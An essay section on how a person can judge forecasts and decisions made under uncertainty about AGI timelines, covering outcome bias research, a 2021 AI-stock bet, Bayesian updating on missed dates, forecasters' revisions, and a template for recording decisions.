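The 30-year-old should ask separately whether her forecast was good, whether her decision was good given the forecast, and whether the outcome was good. Suppose AGI makes everyone rich in 2040 and she never needs her pension. Paying into it turned out badly, because she gave up some spending for nothing. The decision was still right, because she put the chance of an ordinary future at 20% and needed only 10% to justify paying in. Her forecast may have been good too, since things with a 20% chance usually don't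 happen.

A person can't judge a 20% forecast from a single result, but she can judge a batch of smaller forecasts. If she gives a 70% chance to each of ten claims about the next year, about seven should come true. She can also give each forecast a Brier score, which is the square of the gap between her probability and the result (1 if the claim came true, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the claim comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, so she would average 0.21 if seven of the ten came true. Someone who said 50% every time would average 0.25.

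### Judging decisions by their results

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, looked for it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students read two versions of the case, with other cases in between, and the man died in one of them.

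Doctors often know things that a short description leaves out, so the third experiment used gambles. Forty students rated a man's choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, knowing that a fair roulette wheel would determine the outcome of the gamble.

| Decision | Scale | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor operates on the heart | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
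| Man gambles on winning $300 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Man takes the certain $200 | −30 to 30 | 15.1 | 9.3 |

In the bottom row, the man got $200 in both cases. The "bad result" was only that he learned the gamble would have won, but the students still thought less of his decision.

Another experiment gave 111 students the chance to let someone else pick cards for them, with $20 at stake. In one version, the other person tried a deck whose mix of cards was unknown, lost, and switched to an ordinary deck. The switch was sensible because the loss suggested that the unknown deck was a poor one. Yet 12 of the 29 students who read this version became less willing to let that person choose, and only 3 became more willing. When the person made the worse decision to switch after winning with the unknown deck, 13 of 29 students became more willing and 1 became less willing.

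Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. The researchers asked eight students in the first experiment whether results should count, and seven said no, but those seven had still given higher ratings after good results. The effect was limited, since nearly half the pairs of cases in that experiment got equal ratings. The sample of twenty students was also small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and again found that results affected the ratings.

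Results are sometimes fair evidence of whether a plan was good. If the brother doesn't know how a newsletter picks its shares, a long run of losses is a reason to suspect the method. Results also help someone who will make similar decisions again, because repeated results show how likely each outcome is. But nobody can learn much from a single result, and most people choose a first career or have a first child only once.

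When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing it from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. That is hard to do from memory. In an experiment they cite by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew an event's outcome overestimated how likely that outcome would have seemed beforehand. The 30-year-old's best protection against this bias is to write down her probabilities now.

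### A $10,000 bet from 2021

*We need a standard set of community advice* (2021), which calls for default advice about money, describes an investment its writer had already made. He put about $10,000 into Google, Microsoft and Facebook, divided according to how many papers each company had published over the previous two years at NeurIPS and ICML, two machine-learning conferences. He used the paper count as a rough guide to which company would build AGI first.

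This purchase is best judged before looking at how the shares performed. His forecast about investors was good. He thought AGI sounded like a fairy tale to the average hedge fund manager and predicted that betting on it would become very fashionable within a few decades, which happened in about five years.

His way of choosing companies was weaker. Counting papers shows who publishes research, which isn't the same as who will build AGI or profit from it. It also couldn't have led him to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, whose shares the public couldn't buy. He did get a small stake in OpenAI's success through Microsoft, which had invested in it in 2019, but not because of Microsoft's papers. He saw other problems himself, including that buying Google meant buying a search business he didn't care about. One commenter suggested the chip companies ASML and TSMC instead, reasoning that AGI would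 need vast computing power whoever built it. The commenter added that TSMC was exposed to the risk of a conflict between China and Taiwan.

He also invested too much. He would have put in more but had little left, which suggests that most of his savings were in three companies from one industry. That was a large risk for someone who might need the money, whatever the shares did afterwards.

An index fund is the natural comparison for the outcome. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was at about 4,300 at the end of June 2021. On 4 December 2026 it closed at about 7,302, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). So $10,000 in the index would have grown to about $17,000, plus dividends. His bet beat the index only if his three shares are worth more than that.

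Even if his picks have beaten the index, that would be weak evidence for his method. Suppose a good method for picking AI companies has a 60% chance of beating the index over five years, while three large technology companies picked for no good reason have a 45% chance (both figures are invented). Someone who started out 50% sure that his method was good should become only 57% sure after it beat the index.

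The verdict also depends on when it is made. Shares in Facebook, by then called Meta, lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022 and then almost tripled in 2023. Someone might have called the purchase foolish at the end of 2022 and clever a year later, even though the reasoning behind it hadn't changed.

### How much a missed date should change a view

Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views of AGI. On the fast view it has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and on the slow view a 3% chance. If three years pass without AGI, she should compare how likely that was on each view. It had a probability of 0.8³ = 51% on the fast view and 0.97³ = 91% on the slow one. The fast view's new probability is

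0.512 / (0.512 + 0.913) = 36%

| Years without AGI | Probability of the fast view | Chance of AGI in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 45% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 36% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 28% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 5.2% |

If three years pass without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the following year falls only from 11.5% to 9.1%. Dismissing short timelines as nonsense or changing a pension because of those three years would be an overreaction.

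A more confident forecast should lose more credibility when it fails. If the fast view had given AGI a 90% chance of arriving within those three years, its probability would have fallen from 50% to 10%. So if the brother's friend is sure of 2029, she should give up most of her confidence in her view if AGI hasn't arrived when 2030 begins. She would have much less reason to doubt the 50% forecast on her web page.

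People can start judging a detailed scenario before its final date because it makes many predictions along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded theirs. In February 2026, they estimated that progress on the things they could measure was roughly 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Readers could therefore see that events were behind the scenario, but not far behind. In July 2026, the forecasters raised their estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. They were grading their own predictions, although their original 65% was lower than the 75% average they got by counting every prediction equally.

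The lesson can also depend on which period someone checks. Forecasters overestimated AI progress in 2025, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argued that as a group they shouldn't change their views much as a result. By October 2026, Todd was reporting the opposite mistake over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Someone would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever those executives promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

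Epoch AI also points out that two people can agree about test scores and disagree about AGI, because one thinks the tests are a poor measure of progress towards it. High scores wouldn't settle that disagreement. Before the 30-year-old changes her forecast in response to news, she should ask whether the people she disagrees with had expected it.

### How one group's forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has published its members' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, going back years, so readers can see how they changed. The 2018 figure is reconstructed from a forecast Daniel Kokotajlo made at the time.

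| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both medians moved later after *AI 2027* came out, and several newspapers reported that the forecasters had postponed the apocalypse. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes these reports for comparing an old most-likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years in nine months. That is still a big change, and time passing without AGI accounts for at most about nine months of it.

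In April 2026 the medians moved earlier by about a year and a half. AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter but that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised them badly, and they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

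These reversals are consistent with careful forecasting. A forecaster who handles evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go, because if she expects to move to an earlier date, she should do it now. By that standard, Lifland's earlier record looks worse than his recent one. Between 2021 and April 2025 he moved his median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of five in a row towards earlier dates would be 1 in 32. He initially assumed, as a rule of thumb, that people in AI safety are biased towards short timelines, and he partly attributes one of the later revisions to spending time around such people. Since April 2025 he has moved in both directions.

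The November change may prove too large. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings, and then grew less comfortable with his own conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report is evidence only about automating AI research. Many people with long timelines already thought AI might automate its own research and then get stuck, for example because it lacked data from other fields, and the report gives them no reason to change their minds. This is a good objection to the forecasts for AI that beats experts at everything, but it mostly doesn't apply to the forecast for an automated AI researcher. Others have changed their forecasts a lot since the report. Mowshowitz says that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

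Someone who follows every forecast revision can end up changing direction constantly. The brother's doctorate would break even if he had 7.5 useful years left. If graduates facing the same choice had treated Lifland's median as the date their useful years would end, one choosing in April 2025 would have taken a job, one choosing in January 2026 would have started a doctorate, and one choosing in April 2026 would have taken a job. Someone who used a full distribution of dates would have had far less reason to switch.

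### Why regret is a poor guide

If AI kills everyone in 2035, nobody will be left to say that saving for retirement was pointless, whereas if the world carries on, people who spent everything will be easy to find and will warn others not to do the same. The RAND employees who skipped their retirement accounts look foolish today partly because there was no nuclear war.

The 30-year-old would hear the same warnings even if paying into her pension were a mistake. Suppose she puts the chance of an ordinary future at 8% and the chance of catastrophe at 92%. Using her earlier payoffs, paying in has an expected value of 0.08 × 10 − 1 = −0.2, so she should keep the money. Yet everyone alive in 2056 would be in the ordinary future, where the savers are glad and the spenders are sorry. They would advise saving whether the chance of that future had been 8% or 80%.

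Hindsight also misleads people with the altruistic aim. If someone puts off work that might have prevented a catastrophe, and the catastrophe kills everyone, no one survives to blame them. If someone works 70-hour weeks for years and AGI doesn't come, their friends see the exhaustion and conclude that the rush was silly. It may have been, but the fact that everyone survived doesn't show that it was.

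Regret is useful before a decision, when a person can imagine how much she would regret her choice in each possible future and weight that regret by the future's probability. Afterwards, she knows which future happened and can no longer feel the regret she would have had in the others.

### Setting a review date in advance

Investors sometimes place a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a set level, so that they can decide while calm rather than in the middle of a crash. In mid-2025 Valentine, who had been in the rationalist community since 2011, proposed a similar rule for the community's fear of AI. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that the community pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as when the post appeared.

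Valentine compares talk about AI risk to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever, because in that talk AGI is always just around the corner and things always seem to be getting worse. Valentine suspects this is partly because some people project old emotional pain onto the world and then find others who confirm how frightening it is. Valentine also argues that the community has tried to scare people into action for about two decades, with unclear results and a lot of burnout. Valentine accepts that the danger from AI is real and that the theory about emotional pain is hard to test.

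Commenters raised several objections:

- **The date is too early.** One of them said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. For those people, a quiet 2028 would be no surprise.
- **The order is backwards.** Another thought people should relax more now and sprint as the end gets near, with a few always sprinting as a hedge. Valentine agreed, but hadn't thought that relaxing in 2025 was a real option.
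- **A late AGI could be just as dangerous.** If nothing much has changed by 2028, that is evidence for longer timelines but hardly any evidence about what superintelligence will do when it comes. Signs that progress needs ever more computing power, or that better coding tools aren't speeding up research, would be more reassuring.

The objection about the date is largely right. In the example with a 20% view and a 3% view, 31 uneventful months from the post to January 2028 would lower the probability of the faster view only from 50% to 38%. But another commenter pointed out that outsiders mostly see the most dramatic forecasts, such as *AI 2027*. If 2028 is uneventful, those readers should put less trust in whatever brought the forecasts to their attention, even if the average forecaster never expected anything by then.

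The condition is also too vague. Valentine didn't know how to define "basically like it does today" and asked for suggestions. AI has advanced so much since then that January 2028 will probably not feel like mid-2025. Exhausted people would then have no set date to stop and reconsider, though they might need one more than ever.

A review date works better with a condition that a stranger could check. One commenter expected the growth in computing power to slow by around 2030 and thought 2032 or 2034 would be a more reasonable time to compare notes. Another suggested watching in 2027 and 2028 to see whether companies commit to training systems that use five gigawatts of power. A third, who had been thinking about superintelligence since the early 2000s, said they first expected it between 2035 and 2045, moved away from that forecast by 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT existed, and returned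 to it when ChatGPT appeared. They also expected language models to stall before 2028, a prediction that anyone can check and that looks wrong so far.

The 30-year-old needs to review both her forecast and how she is coping. She can review the forecast once a year, or sooner after major news. She needs to check how she is coping even if the forecast hasn't changed, because she could be right about AGI and still be sleeping badly.

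### Earlier groups that expected the end

When Valentine's parents were young, people warned them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the 21st century. Later they heard warnings about the millennium computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012, and they took each new warning as more of the same.

The early Christians are a closer comparison, because many of them expected Jesus to return within their lifetimes. *Biblical advice for people with short AI timelines*, a blog post by someone with many friends who expect the world to change completely within 20 or 30 years, describes Christians who quit their jobs and sold their property. The second letter to the Thessalonians, which the post attributes to the apostle Paul, tells people who had become idle busybodies to go back to work. The letter also discusses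 the expected return, but doesn't present it as the cause of the idleness. Church leaders also told believers to stay married to spouses who didn't share their faith, and to behave in ways their neighbours would respect. A few people spread the message full time with their community's support, while most kept their ordinary jobs. The post suggests that the modern equivalent would include having a pension.

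A reader asked how good this advice was without the benefit of hindsight. The post's writer thought it was pretty solid, though hard to test. The advice is interesting because it came from people who shared the expectation, and they told believers to keep working without denying that the end was coming. Someone who is sure of AGI by 2030 can accept the same advice, since a job pays the rent until then and helps if the date is wrong.

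The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether AGI is coming. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be alive to look back on one that came true. Some warnings also failed partly because people acted on them, as when programmers spent years repairing computer systems before 2000. *AI 2027* could prove wrong for the same reason if it helps bring about a pause. Forecasters can also measure AI's abilities every few months and revise their dates in either direction, whereas nobody could measure how close the Second Coming was.

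Earlier failures show that a group of sincere, intelligent people can feel certain that the end is near and be wrong. So the 30-year-old should give very little weight to how certain her friends feel. But this doesn't change how much weight she should give to a measurement of how fast AI is improving.

### A one-page decision record

The 30-year-old can protect herself from most of these mistakes by writing one page for each big decision, on the day she makes it. Here is one for her savings, with invented details:

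| Part of the record | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Date | 5 December 2026 |
| Decision | Save 25% of my pay this year. Put enough into the pension to get my employer's full contribution and keep the rest where I can reach it. |
| What I turned down | Saving nothing. Putting everything into the pension. |
| Forecast | 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2031. 20% chance of an ordinary future when I am 60. |
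| Where it came from | Two groups of forecasters who disagree, and my own guess. My friends read the same forecasts, so I have not counted them. |
| Break-even | The pension is worth it if the chance of an ordinary future is above 10%. |
| Known cost | If AGI makes everyone rich or kills us, I will have given up some spending for nothing. I accept that. |
| Predictions for December 2027 | 80%: I still have this job. 25%: an AI company has replaced most of its human researchers. 30%: governments have agreed on a pause. |
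| What would change the plan | If I put the chance of an ordinary future below 10% twice, a month apart, I stop paying into the pension. If I lose my job, I stop saving and live on the money I can reach. |
| Next review | 5 December 2027, or within a month of a pause or a big change in the forecasts I used. |
| How I am | Sleeping well. Reading too much news. |
| Grades, to fill in later | Forecast: … Decision: … Outcome: … |

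She shouldn't edit the page afterwards. If her forecast changes, she can start a new page and keep the old one, so she can see how often she changes her mind and in which direction. She should also record a choice she can't undo, such as having a child, but in the row about changing the plan she would write how she and her partner will cope if things go badly.

At the review, she should first score the three predictions, then grade the decision using only what is on the page, and check her account balance last.
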